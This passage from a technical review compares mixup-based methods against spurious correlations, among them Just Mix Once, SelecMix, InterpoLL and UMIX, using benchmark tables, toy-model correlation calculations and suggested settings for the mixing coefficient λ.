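For half of the epochs they drew λ uniformly between 0 and 1, and for the other half from Beta(2, 5), to favour blends close to the minority example. But in their formula, λ (α in the paper) is the share of the minority example. Beta(2, 5) has a mean of 2/7, so as written it favours the majority example. Anyone who reimplements the method has to decide whether the formula or the choice of Beta(2, 5) is a mistake.

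Both methods use group labels in a small validation set to decide when to stop the first stage. Worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation only | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| Just Mix Once | Validation only | 87.5 | 83.3 | 72.5 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

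The gain over repetition is small on Waterbirds, clearer on CelebA and absent on MultiNLI. In a separate test on Waterbirds, Giannone and colleagues mixed images at random within each class, without using the list, and did much worse on the worst group, which agrees with the toy model.

The list is inaccurate. After 40 epochs on Waterbirds, it contained 268 images, of which only 115 belonged to a minority group, and it missed the other 125 minority images. Replacing the list with the true minority groups hardly helped *Just Mix Once*, which reached 86.1% on Waterbirds, slightly less than with the list, and 85.6% on CelebA. *Just Train Twice* fell to 75.9% and 57.2% with the true groups, which Giannone and colleagues attribute to repeating the minority images too often. One likely reason mixing tolerates errors in the list is that a wrongly listed waterbird on water is usually blended with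 another waterbird on water, which does little harm.

The timing of the list matters much more. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for different lengths of the first stage:

| Epochs before listing errors | Final network chosen by worst-group accuracy | Final network chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.2 | 39.7 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 72.7 |
| 40 | 87.5 | 81.8 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
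| 100 | 81.3 | 69.0 |

After 10 epochs the network probably still makes errors of every kind. After 100 it has begun to memorise the exceptions, and once it has memorised all of them there are no errors left to list. Without any group labels, one could pick the training length with the highest average accuracy, which was 50 epochs in this experiment. That would give a worst-group accuracy of 82.6%, about five points below the best result with a labelled validation set but ten above ERM.

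### Guessing the background with a biased model

Hwang and colleagues took a different route and trained a second network to rely on the spurious feature as much as possible. This network turns each image into a list of numbers z, and its training pulls images with the same label together. For two images i and k in a batch, let p_ik be their similarity relative to the other images:

p_ik = exp(zᵢ·z_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)

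Here τ is a constant, and j runs over all images in the batch except i. The standard loss averages −log p_ik over all same-label pairs. Hwang and colleagues multiply each term by p_ik raised to a positive power q, so a pair counts for more if its images are similar. With q = 0.5, a pair with p_ik = 0.2 counts about three times as much as one with p_ik = 0.02. Early in training, the similar pairs are mostly those with the same colour or background, because the network learns these features first. The extra weight makes the network concentrate on them further.

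The main network trains at the same time, on blends that SelecMix forms as follows:

1. Choose at random, for the whole batch, between same-label and different-label pairs.
2. For each image, search the batch for a partner. In the same-label case take the least similar image with that label, and in the different-label case the most similar image with another label.
3. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1, and give the original image the smaller of λ and 1−λ as its share. On average this is one quarter.
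4. Give the blend the partner's label in full.

Suppose most zeros are red and most sevens are green. For a red zero, the most similar image with another label might be a red seven. The blend is then mostly a red seven and its label is "seven", so predicting the digit from its colour would give the wrong answer, "zero". The method assumes that the original image usually follows the pattern linking colour to digit and that its partner breaks it.

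SelecMix searches only within one batch, which is a weakness when exceptions are very rare. If 0.5% of images break the rule, about half of all batches of 128 contain no exceptions, so SelecMix can blend only ordinary images in those batches.

Hwang and colleagues added a set of faces with age as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The percentages in the headings are the shares of training images that break the rule, and the scores are again overall accuracies:

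| Method | MNIST, 0.5% | MNIST, 5% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | CIFAR-10, 5% | Faces, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.7 | 82.1 | 23.3 | 42.0 | 56.2 |
| Random mixup | 36.9 | 76.3 | 23.5 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| LISA, true feature labels | 60.9 | 88.7 | 32.7 | 51.6 | 65.2 |
| SelecMix, true feature labels | 70.6 | 90.2 | 37.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 |
| SelecMix, guessed | 70.5 | 91.6 | 38.1 | 54.0 | 71.6 |

On the two artificial datasets, the guesses work as well as the true labels. SelecMix also beats LISA when both have the true labels, most clearly where exceptions are rarest. Both methods then choose the same kinds of partner, so SelecMix's advantage comes from how it blends the examples. With same-label pairs alone, the methods differ only in the distribution of λ, because the rule about the partner's label makes no difference. SelecMix still led by 58.1% to 49.0% on Coloured MNIST with 0.5% exceptions.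 Giving the rare example a larger share of the mix therefore explains a good part of SelecMix's success.

SelecMix improved on ERM by 15 points on the faces, even though a classifier attached to the biased network could identify their gender in only 59.1% of cases. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, such a classifier could identify the type of damage in 95.5% of cases when 0.5% of the training images were exceptions. Identifying gender accurately is therefore very unlikely to explain the gain on the faces, and the paper offers no other explanation.

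### When the guess is wrong

Both kinds of guess assume that the network learns the spurious feature first. Hwang and colleagues concede that their artificial datasets satisfy this assumption by construction, and that their method could increase reliance on spurious features where the assumption fails. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such a failure. If the task on Coloured MNIST is to name the colour instead of the digit, the easy feature is the correct one.

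They propose to look for images that lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own, in the features of an ordinary trained network. In their simplified model, the bird has strength 1, the background has strength B, and a share ρ of the images follows the rule. The minority images end up on the wrong side exactly when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the background has to be at least 1.05 times as strong as the bird for the test to detect it. With ρ = 0.8, it has to be at least 1.29 times as strong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses weaker spurious features.

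They then correct the features and retrain the classifier without mixup. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 73.1% on MultiNLI, slightly above *Just Mix Once* on all three. The method uses no group labels, even for validation.

Wrong labels are a more common danger. A mislabelled image looks like an exception. Suppose that 10% of the Waterbirds labels are flipped at random. About 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are then labelled "waterbird", while about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep their correct label. Seven out of eight images labelled as waterbirds on land are therefore landbirds. Group labels don't prevent this, since they combine the background with the wrong label. LISA would blend these landbirds with waterbirds on water and train the network to predict "waterbird" for the blends.

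In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much label noise hurts methods that rely on high losses. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% for Group DRO and from 88.3% to 52.9% for AFR, which retrains the last layer of a network with more weight on high-loss images. They did not test any form of mixup on noisy labels. Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix under much milder noise, with up to 5% wrong labels, and it stayed ahead of ERM, random mixup and two other methods that guess the spurious feature.

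The 2026 paper proposes a replacement, POTER, which fell only to 85.3% under the same 30% noise. POTER weights each training image by how well it matches correctly labelled minority images from the validation set that have the same label. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" does not look like the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. The method needs a validation set with clean labels and examples of every minority group.

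With the original labels, POTER scored 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. The old LISA results were lower, at 89.2% and 89.3%, even though LISA needs group labels for the whole training set. LISA kept a small lead on Coloured MNIST and CivilComments. The 2022 methods are therefore no longer the obvious first choice for these benchmarks, but researchers are still finding new uses for selective pairing. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025), for example, applies it to software that picks exam questions for each candidate.

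### A procedure for choosing partners

For someone who has decided to use mixup, the evidence suggests the following order of decisions. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Check the labels.** Look at a sample of the images that seem to break the rule. If many of them are simply mislabelled, correct them before pairing anything.
2. **With group labels, measure the correlation** between background and label, for instance with Cramér's V. If there is none, use random partners. If it is weak, use same-label pairs and ignore the background.
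3. **With a strong correlation and two backgrounds,** start with p_sel = 0.5. Also try 0 and 1, since the better kind of pair differs between datasets, and keep the value with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.
4. **With many backgrounds,** start with same-label pairs across different backgrounds, p_sel = 1.
5. **With group labels for the validation set only,** pair early errors with other images of the same label, and use worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to list the errors. Run POTER or a similar reweighting method as well, because it may do better without mixing.
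6. **With no group labels,** form the same pairs and choose the timing by average accuracy. First check that the early errors really do have unusual backgrounds, because otherwise the pairs will not weaken the correlation.

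## Drawing the mixing coefficient

After a program chooses two photographs, the number λ sets their shares of the blend. The distribution of λ has little effect on a spurious correlation when partners are random, but it matters more, mainly through its mean, when they are selected. If the minority example gets less than half of the blend on average, part of the link between background and label usually survives. InterpoLL, a recent method for text, gives the minority example less than half on average, yet in its own experiments this worked better than symmetric rules that rank far higher in the toy model.

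### Symmetric draws

The usual choice is Beta(α, α) with α equal to 1 or 2. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1, the uniform distribution, for their 2017 experiments on CIFAR, and LISA uses α = 2. Jin and colleagues mention BC, a method from the same period as mixup, which also drew its mixing ratio uniformly. These settings differ in how often the second image is more than a faint trace:

| α | Draws in which both images have a share of at least 10% | Average share of the larger image |
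|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.69 |

The last column has a use in theory. *FIXED* (2022), a paper on classifiers that must work on new kinds of images, writes the random mixup loss in terms of it. If x̄ is the average training image and θ̄ the average share of the larger image, mixup turns image xᵢ into

x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄) + δᵢ

where δᵢ is random noise with mean zero. The label changes in the same way. At α = 1, mixup therefore removes a quarter of the difference between an image and the average image, and adds noise. The factor θ̄ is the same for the background and for the bird, so it gives the network no reason to prefer one to the other.

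θ is the larger of λ and 1−λ, so it lies between 1/2 and 1, while λ runs from 0 to 1. If partners are chosen at random, training with θ is equivalent to training with λ, because a mix of 30% A and 70% B gives the same image and label whichever image comes first, and both orders are equally likely. Using θ instead of λ changes the training only if the program picks the first image and its partner by different rules.

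### Always blending half and half

In *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the case where λ is 1/2 for every pair, which is the limit of Beta(α, α) as α grows. They wanted to know whether mixup makes a network learn all the features that predict a class when ordinary training would learn only one.

In their simplest model, each class has its own two features, which we can think of as a background and a bird. An image contains the background with strength β and the bird with strength 1−β, where β is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 0.9. A linear model gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

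Suppose a model puts a weight of 10 on each class's background and ignores the birds. It gives a waterbird image with β = 0.8 a score of 8 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", and a landbird image with β = 0.5 a score of 5 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird". Both predictions are right with over 99% confidence, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. On the midpoint of the two images, the scores are 4 for "waterbird" and 2.5 for "landbird", which gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.82. The midpoint's label is half waterbird and half landbird, so the loss is 0.951, well above the minimum of 0.693.

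A model with a weight of 5 on the background and 5 on the bird gives every unmixed image a score of 5 for its own class, whatever β is. It then gives every midpoint of a waterbird and a landbird a score of 2.5 for each class, which minimizes the loss on that midpoint. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a linear model can reach the lowest possible midpoint loss only if it weights both features equally.

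This argument works only for λ = 1/2. At λ = 0.7, the evenly weighted model has scores of 3.5 and 1.5, and predicts 0.88 where the label is 0.7. No evenly weighted model can match the labels at every λ. Chidambaram and colleagues still expect any reasonable distribution of λ to teach both features, with nearly equal weights.

They also found that during training, the midpoint loss keeps pushing up the weaker feature's weight even when it trails the other by at least log k, where k is the number of classes. The gradient is then at least of order 1/k². Under ordinary training, once the gap reaches C log k, the gradient is at most of order 1/k^(0.1C−1), so it fades as the gap grows.

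Their main theorems extend the result to a two-layer convolutional network on noisier data. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies an image correctly when the other feature of its class is set to zero. With high probability, networks trained either way classify every training example correctly, but ordinary training learns exactly one feature for nearly all classes, while Midpoint Mixup learns both features for every class. The proofs need many classes and an input dimension that grows at least as fast as k²⁰, though Chidambaram and colleagues say these conditions are far from tight.

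In this theory both features always point to the right class, so there is no minority group. A model that learns all features also learns the spurious one. When the evenly weighted model classifies a waterbird on land, the bird adds to the waterbird score and the background adds to the landbird score, so the model is right only when the bird feature is stronger, which is half of the time. Equal weights help most when the spurious feature is missing at test time, and less when it points to the wrong class, as it does in the minority groups of Waterbirds.

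The experiment in the paper tests the case of a missing feature. Chidambaram and colleagues attached a second image to every training image as extra colour channels. The second image came from a different class, always the same one for a given label, so it predicted the label perfectly. They multiplied the real image by a random number γ between 0 and 1 and the attached image by 1−γ. At test time the extra channels were empty. They trained a ResNet-18 with random partners on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothes, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs:

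| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.55 | 27.77 | 69.28 |
| Midpoint, λ = 1/2 | 14.84 | 22.29 | 53.61 |
| Uniform λ | 9.66 | 18.52 | 53.42 |

Drawing λ uniformly did better than fixing it at 1/2 on two datasets and equally well on the third. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that their theory assumes training on all possible pairs, which was not feasible in their experiments. Even so, the table gives no practical reason to fix λ at 1/2. With same-label pairs there is a reason not to, because an even blend produces a constant background.

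The gains over ERM are still interesting because random mixup leaves a linear least-squares fit unchanged, but here it cut the error of a real network by 7 to 16 points. Random mixup seems able to move a network towards a second feature when the two features never disagree in training.

### Separate coefficients for image and label

A program could also blend the images with one coefficient and the labels with another. In the toy model this does not help with random partners. Let λ be the share for images and μ the share for labels. The covariance of the mixed label with the mixed background is then 0.90h, and its covariance with the mixed bird feature is h, where

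h = E[λμ + (1−λ)(1−μ)]

The factor h is the same for both features, so both least-squares weights shrink by the same proportion. If λ and μ are independent and uniform, for example, both weights fall to 75% of their unmixed values. The ratio between them, which decides how the classifier treats a waterbird on land, stays where it was. (This calculation and the other toy-model figures below come from none of the papers.)

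When partners are selected, using separate coefficients for the image and label can have a strong effect. SelecMix, the method of Hwang and colleagues, gives the partner about three quarters of the image on average but the whole label. For example, when it blends a waterbird on water with a landbird partner on water, the background is still water but the label becomes entirely "landbird". If all its different-label pairs shared a background, the correlation between background and label would go from 0.90 to −0.90. With a single coefficient for both image and label, drawn symmetrically, the correlation would be zero.

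### Several coefficients for one pair

Many implementations draw a single λ for a whole batch, so the gradient depends heavily on one random number. *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces *multi-mix*, which blends each pair K times at once, using K values of λ drawn from the same Beta distribution. (Its λ is the partner's share, which makes no difference for a symmetric distribution.) The multiple blends are meant to show the network an ordered path from one image to the other and to make the gradients less noisy.

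They proved that the variance of the gradient falls as K rises. They also compared their method with a larger batch of KB pairs that all share one λ, which costs the same as K blends of B pairs. Multi-mix has the smaller variance if

B ≥ (variance between pairs, averaged over λ) / (variance between values of λ, averaged over pairs)

The comparison leaves out the simple alternative of blending KB different pairs and drawing a separate λ for each. If the pairs are independent, this averages both sources of noise over KB draws, so its variance is no larger than that of either method. Shen and colleagues might reply that their blends also form a path, which blends of independent pairs do not.

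On CIFAR-100, one network had a test error of 23.5% without mixing, 22.5% with ordinary mixup and 20.6% with Puzzle-mix, which combines selected regions of the images instead of averaging whole ones. Multi-mix, which here used Puzzle-mix with several values of λ instead of one, reduced the error to 19.2%. This gain is in overall accuracy. For a minority group of 56 photographs, a new partner adds a new bird and a new background, while another λ only changes the proportions of a blend the network has already seen.

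### Coefficients that depend on the pair

Other methods let λ depend on the two images. Jin and colleagues describe AdaMixUp, which learns the mixing ratio during training to avoid manifold intrusion, in which a blend of two classes looks like a real example of another class, so its mixed label is wrong. They also mention Local Mixup, which keeps the blends but gives less weight to those of images that lie far apart.

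Preferring similar pairs may be counterproductive against spurious features. Same-label pairing is meant to blend photographs with different backgrounds, which are likely to lie far apart. In the toy model with random partners, the correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.93 if the program draws λ uniformly but leaves a pair unblended when both the birds and the backgrounds differ.

The opposite preference also has little effect. If λ is symmetric for every pair but its spread depends on which features the two photographs share, the correlation can only range from 0.82 to 0.94. The range is narrow because both photographs follow the rule in about 90% of random pairs, and no value of λ can make these pairs contradict it.

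### Giving one example the larger share

With selected partners, the mean of λ decides how much of the correlation remains. In the same-label pairs of the toy model, the mixed background is (2λ−1)aᵢ and the label is yᵢ. For any distribution of λ, the correlation is

0.90 × E[2λ−1] / √E[(2λ−1)²]

With a uniform λ, the first expectation is zero, and so is the correlation. Replacing λ with the larger of λ and 1−λ always gives the first photograph the larger weight. 2λ−1 is then uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3, so the correlation is 0.90 × 0.5 / 0.577 = 0.78. Most of the correlation returns because 95% of the first photographs follow the rule and their own background now outweighs the partner's.

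Changing α does not fix this, because the correlation is 0.81 at α = 0.5 and 0.75 at α = 2, and it never falls below 0.72. If a program instead balances the groups by drawing the first photographs equally often from all four, the dominant background is the unusual one half the time, and the correlation is zero even with a one-sided range. A small change to the line of code that draws λ can therefore undo selective mixing in one implementation and have no effect in another.

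SelecMix has the opposite asymmetry, because the partner with the unusual background dominates its same-label pairs. The toy model puts the correlation at −0.78, so the background now predicts the wrong label about as strongly as it used to predict the right one. Yet SelecMix beat LISA in the tests of Hwang and colleagues. Two features of those tests probably weakened the reversal. Coloured MNIST has ten colours, so a digit without its usual colour can have any of nine others, which makes the reversed clue weak. Many batches also contained no exception that could serve as a partner.

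In *Just Mix Once*, Giannone and colleagues tried two rules for blending the listed early errors on Waterbirds. Drawing λ uniformly raised worst-group accuracy above that of ERM, but not to the level of *Just Train Twice*. Switching to Beta(2, 5) for half of the epochs closed the gap. They note sensitivity to this distribution as a limitation of their method.

In those epochs the formula favours the majority example, although the aim was to favour the minority. If the list were perfect, the correlation over the whole of training would be 0.39 under the formula and −0.39 under the stated aim. The uniform draw would reduce the correlation to zero, yet it performed worse.

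When Giannone and colleagues used full group labels, a uniform λ was enough for their method to reach a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. A variant that mixes in images from the group with the highest current loss, and also trains with the Group DRO loss, reached 91.3% and 90.0%. These runs differ from the earlier ones in more than λ, but they suggest that choosing good partners reduces the need to tune λ.

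A cleaner comparison on Waterbirds appears in Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*. Their method, GroupMix, gives every group a weight g that is larger for smaller groups. One version draws λ from Beta(g₁α, g₂β), where g₁ and g₂ are the weights of the two examples' groups. With α = β, the mean of λ is g₁/(g₁+g₂). If a waterbird on land has twice the group weight of its partner, it gets two thirds of the blend on average. Two of the versions, V3 and V4, share the same loss and differ only in whether λ depends on the groups. Liu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, an alternative to networks such as ResNet-50, five times with each version and obtained these accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets:

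| Version | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| V3, larger share for small groups | 92.6 (0.8) | 94.1 (0.7) |
| V4, ordinary λ | 91.9 (0.9) | 96.0 (0.5) |
| Group DRO | 92.6 (0.5) | 93.2 (0.5) |

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that λ should depend on the group. But the 0.7-point gain on the worst group is only about 1.3 times its standard error, while the 1.9-point loss in the average is about five times its standard error. All of these runs also used batches with equal numbers of examples from each group, so sampling had removed the correlation before mixing. The table therefore measures what an asymmetric λ adds when groups are already balanced, which appears to be little.

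Teney and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds suggest the same. Resampling without blending, which corresponds to a λ that is always 0 or 1, did as well as the best form of selective mixup. The pairing rules also ranked similarly with and without blending. If blending does not help on this dataset, its exact proportions are unlikely to matter much.

### InterpoLL

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, developed an asymmetric method for text that needs no group labels in training. InterpoLL works in these steps:

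1. Train a small auxiliary network on the task in the ordinary way. In the main experiments this is TinyBERT, a reduced version of the language model BERT.
2. Call every training example that the small network misclassifies a minority example, and every other example a majority example.
3. For each majority example in a batch, pick a random minority example with the same label.
4. Draw λ from Uniform(0, 0.5). Here λ is the partner's share, so the minority example contributes a quarter on average and never more than half.
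5. Blend the two representations, which are the lists of numbers that the main network computes for each text before its final classification step: z = (1−λ)·f(majority) + λ·f(minority).
6. Leave the minority examples in the batch unblended, and train on the batch as usual.

Both texts have the same label, so mixing them never changes it. Korakakis and colleagues chose the range from 0 to 0.5 so that the majority example stays mostly intact. They want the network to keep fitting these examples without relying on the shortcut (their word for a spurious feature).

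InterpoLL was compared with random mixup and LISA, using BERT as the main network and averaging results over five runs. MNLI accuracy measures performance on ordinary examples, and HANS tests for reliance on words shared between the premise and hypothesis. For Amazon reviews, the score is the accuracy at the 10th percentile.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority | Amazon reviews |
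|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 62.4 | 85.2 | 63.5 | 53.8 |
| Random mixup | 84.7 | 69.3 | 84.9 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| LISA | 84.5 | 72.2 | 84.4 | 70.7 | 53.9 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 73.9 | 55.2 |

InterpoLL scored 13.2 points higher than ERM on HANS and 0.3 lower on MNLI. It also beat LISA, which used group labels, by 3.4 points on HANS. The standard deviations were 0.7 and 0.8, so this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. In another table, Group DRO, which also used group information, reached 72.5% on HANS. Averaged over HANS and two similar tests, on fact checking and on duplicate questions, InterpoLL scored 67.1%, Group DRO 63.2% and ERM 50.7%.

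Random mixup improved on ERM by 6.9 points on HANS, although it does not pick out the minority. As in the experiment with attached images, it helped a real network where the linear model predicts no change.

The gain from InterpoLL is smaller for stronger networks. On HANS it raised the accuracy of BERT-large from 73.8% to 78.2%, GPT2-large from 70.8% to 77.4%, and T5-3B, the largest network in the study, at about three billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5%. The choice of auxiliary network hardly mattered. With five alternatives to TinyBERT, including one that uses the main network's own errors after two epochs, accuracy on HANS stayed between 74.8% and 75.3%.

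The table does not isolate the effect of λ, because InterpoLL, unlike LISA, also infers the groups, leaves the minority examples unblended, and mixes only within a label. Korakakis and colleagues therefore also varied the distribution alone, training InterpoLL on MNLI with the partner's share drawn from Uniform(0, 0.5), Uniform(0, 1), the U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5) and the bell-shaped Beta(2, 2), and testing on MNLI and HANS. Uniform(0, 0.5) did best, and they call the drop in accuracy with the other three drastic. They suggest that the other distributions either put so much of the minority example into the blend that the network can no longer fit the majority, or weaken the shortcut too little.

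All three alternatives give the partner half of the blend on average, whereas Uniform(0, 0.5) gives it a quarter. The smaller average share did better in this setting, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the average from that of the cap at one half.

Another variant reversed the direction, blending majority representations into the minority examples and leaving the majority examples unchanged. This improved accuracy on majority examples and reduced it on minority examples.

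### Does cancelling the correlation explain the gains?

The toy model can represent each of these variants. As before, 95% of the examples follow the rule, and the auxiliary network is assumed to identify the other 5% perfectly. A majority example with partner's share λ has a mixed background of (1−2λ)y, and an unblended minority example has a background of −y. For Uniform(0, 0.5), 1−2λ has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so

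covariance = 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.425

variance of the background = 0.95 × 1/3 + 0.05 = 0.367

correlation = 0.425 / √0.367 = 0.70

For Uniform(0, 1) the mean of 1−2λ is zero. Only the unblended minority examples contribute to the covariance, which is −0.05, and the correlation is −0.08. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the least-squares fit on its worst group of unblended examples, in per cent:

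| Partner's share | Correlation | Worst-group accuracy in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.90 | under 0.1 |
| InterpoLL reversed, Uniform(0, 0.5) | 0.94 | under 0.1 |
| InterpoLL, Uniform(0, 0.5) | 0.70 | 29 |
| InterpoLL, Uniform(0, 0.75) | 0.35 | 70 |
| InterpoLL, Uniform(0, 1) | −0.08 | 82 |
| InterpoLL, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | −0.07 | 82 |
| InterpoLL, Beta(2, 2) | −0.10 | 81 |

The model correctly predicts that InterpoLL beats ERM, because even a correlation of 0.70 makes the fit rely more on the core feature than it does under ERM. It also correctly predicts that the reversed version does not help the minority, because that version strengthens the correlation. But the model ranks Uniform(0, 0.5) far below the three symmetric distributions, and Korakakis and colleagues found the opposite. So cancelling the correlation cannot fully explain the results, and a rule that cancels it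 exactly is not necessarily the best one.

Part of the reason is probably that heavy blending does no harm in the toy model, where the average of two waterbirds is a waterbird with less noise. With text, however, averaging the representations of two unrelated sentence pairs may produce something that resembles no real sentence pair. Keeping the share to at most one half makes the training inputs closer to the unblended text the network has to classify in testing.

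The quality of the minority list may also matter. On MNLI, the small auxiliary network found 95.1% of the true minority examples, but this recall figure does not measure how many of the listed examples were merely difficult or mislabelled. Examples from this list make up half of the blended representation on average with Uniform(0, 1), but only a quarter with Uniform(0, 0.5), so the narrower range limits the damage from a bad list.

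Korakakis and colleagues ran other experiments that bear on how the method affects the shortcut. In one, they added a prefix to the second sentence that named the correct label with probability p and a random label otherwise. In the test set, the prefix always named a random label.

| p | ERM | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| 0.6 | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| 0.8 | 55.9 | 72.9 |

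InterpoLL made no difference when the prefix was unreliable, but helped by up to 17 points once the prefix was right most of the time. This supports the view that InterpoLL weakens a dominant spurious correlation.

The network still seems to keep the information about the shortcuts. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a second classifier could read three shortcuts from the representations, where a higher score means easier reading. The score for word overlap was 2.9 under ERM and 2.7 under InterpoLL. For one sentence being a subsequence of the other, it was 2.5 under both, and for negation it was 2.7 under ERM and 2.5 under InterpoLL. These differences are within the spread between runs. InterpoLL therefore gained 13 points on HANS with almost no change in how easily the shortcuts could be read. The network may detect word overlap as well as before but give it less weight in its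 final decision, as one would expect from the toy model.

Korakakis and colleagues also removed all entailments with high word overlap and all contradictions containing a negation from the MNLI training data. InterpoLL then scored 71.9% on HANS, compared with 54.3% for ERM. They take this as evidence that InterpoLL works even without an easy shortcut in the training data. However, removing these examples creates a new shortcut, because high word overlap now occurs only with the neutral and contradiction labels.

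Some of the paper's numbers may be unreliable. It reports that ERM's accuracy on MNLI falls from 84.9% to 41.8% when 5% of the training labels are corrupted, which is a surprisingly large drop for so little noise. In the table on reading shortcuts, two methods have identical scores and standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem directly concerns the comparison of distributions, but it would be worth repeating that comparison independently.

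### Defaults and a small sweep

The evidence is too thin to name one best distribution, but it supports these starting points:

| Situation | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Random partners | Uniform(0, 1) |
| Selected partners, groups known | Beta(2, 2), as in LISA, or Uniform(0, 1) |
| Images, minority inferred from early errors | Uniform(0, 1), then test a larger share for the minority |
| Text, minority inferred from errors | Minority share from Uniform(0, 0.5), minority examples also kept unblended |

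When partners are random, further tuning of λ is a poor use of computing time, because a symmetric rule for drawing λ doesn't change the correlation if it ignores which examples are being mixed. A sweep of five settings covers the main possibilities for selected partners. The partners and group sampling should stay the same throughout the sweep.

1. **λ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.** This is resampling without blending. If no other setting beats it, the blending is unnecessary.
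2. **Uniform(0, 1).**
3. **Beta(2, 2),** which produces more blends near one half.
4. **Minority share from Uniform(0, 0.5),** the range of InterpoLL.
5. **Minority share from Uniform(0.5, 1),** which favours the minority, as SelecMix does and *Just Mix Once* intended.

The code should assign the share to the minority example, not to whichever example comes first. Otherwise, the fourth and fifth settings will be identical in a program that balances its groups. If the fourth setting beats the second, Uniform(0, 0.75) is also worth trying, because in the toy model it removes most of the correlation and still gives the majority example the larger share on average.

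The selection should use worst-group accuracy on validation data, averaged over at least three runs per setting. Three runs are enough to reveal differences of several points. A difference as small as the 0.7 points between the two versions of GroupMix would need about twelve runs per setting to reach two standard errors, assuming a similar spread between runs. When the settings are closer than that, the first setting is the sensible choice because it is the simplest.

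## Weighting the loss and choosing what to blend

A program can multiply the loss on rare photographs by a weight instead of resampling them. UMIX combines such weights with random mixup, so it doesn't need selected partners or group labels for the training set. To blend two photographs, a program can average the whole images, average the network's internal representations of them, paste a rectangle from one into the other, or cut out the bird and put it in front of another background. Only the last method can remove the link between background and label with random partners and no weights, but it requires knowing where the bird is.

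### How UMIX weights a mixed pair

Han and colleagues start from a weakness of ordinary weighting. A large network can bring its loss on every training image close to zero, and 80 times almost nothing is still almost nothing. The weights therefore lose their effect late in training. Blends are new at every step and much harder to memorise, so weights on blends should keep working. UMIX has five steps:

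1. Train a network in the ordinary way and record, after each epoch, which training examples it misclassifies.
2. For each example, compute the uncertainty uᵢ, which is the share of the recorded epochs in which the network got it wrong. On Waterbirds, recording starts at epoch 50 and covers 50 epochs.
3. Turn the uncertainty into a weight, wᵢ = ηuᵢ + 1. The constant η is 80 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 3 on CivilComments.
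4. Train a second network on random pairs. With probability σ, draw λ from Beta(α, α) and blend the pair. Otherwise use one of the two examples unblended. On Waterbirds, σ and α are both 0.5.
5. Multiply each half of the mixup loss by the weight of the example it belongs to:

wᵢλ ℓ(f(x̃), yᵢ) + wⱼ(1−λ) ℓ(f(x̃), yⱼ)

Suppose the first network misclassified a certain waterbird on land in 20 of the 50 epochs. Its uncertainty is 0.4 and its weight is 80 × 0.4 + 1 = 33. Its partner is a landbird on land that the network always got right, with weight 1. Let λ be 0.3, so the waterbird supplies 30% of the image, and let the second network give the blend a probability of 0.2 for "waterbird". The loss is

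33 × 0.3 × 1.609 + 1 × 0.7 × 0.223 = 15.93 + 0.16 = 16.09

Ordinary mixup would give 0.64. The weights also change which prediction minimises the loss. In ordinary mixup it is a waterbird probability of 0.3, but here the waterbird term has a weight of 9.9 and the landbird term 0.7, so the best prediction is 9.9/10.6, or 0.93. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which extends the method, proves in general that the weighted loss equals an ordinary loss with the label tilted towards the heavier example, multiplied by an overall weight (10.6 in this case). UMIX therefore gives the image and label different coefficients, as SelecMix does, but in UMIX the tilt depends on the pair.

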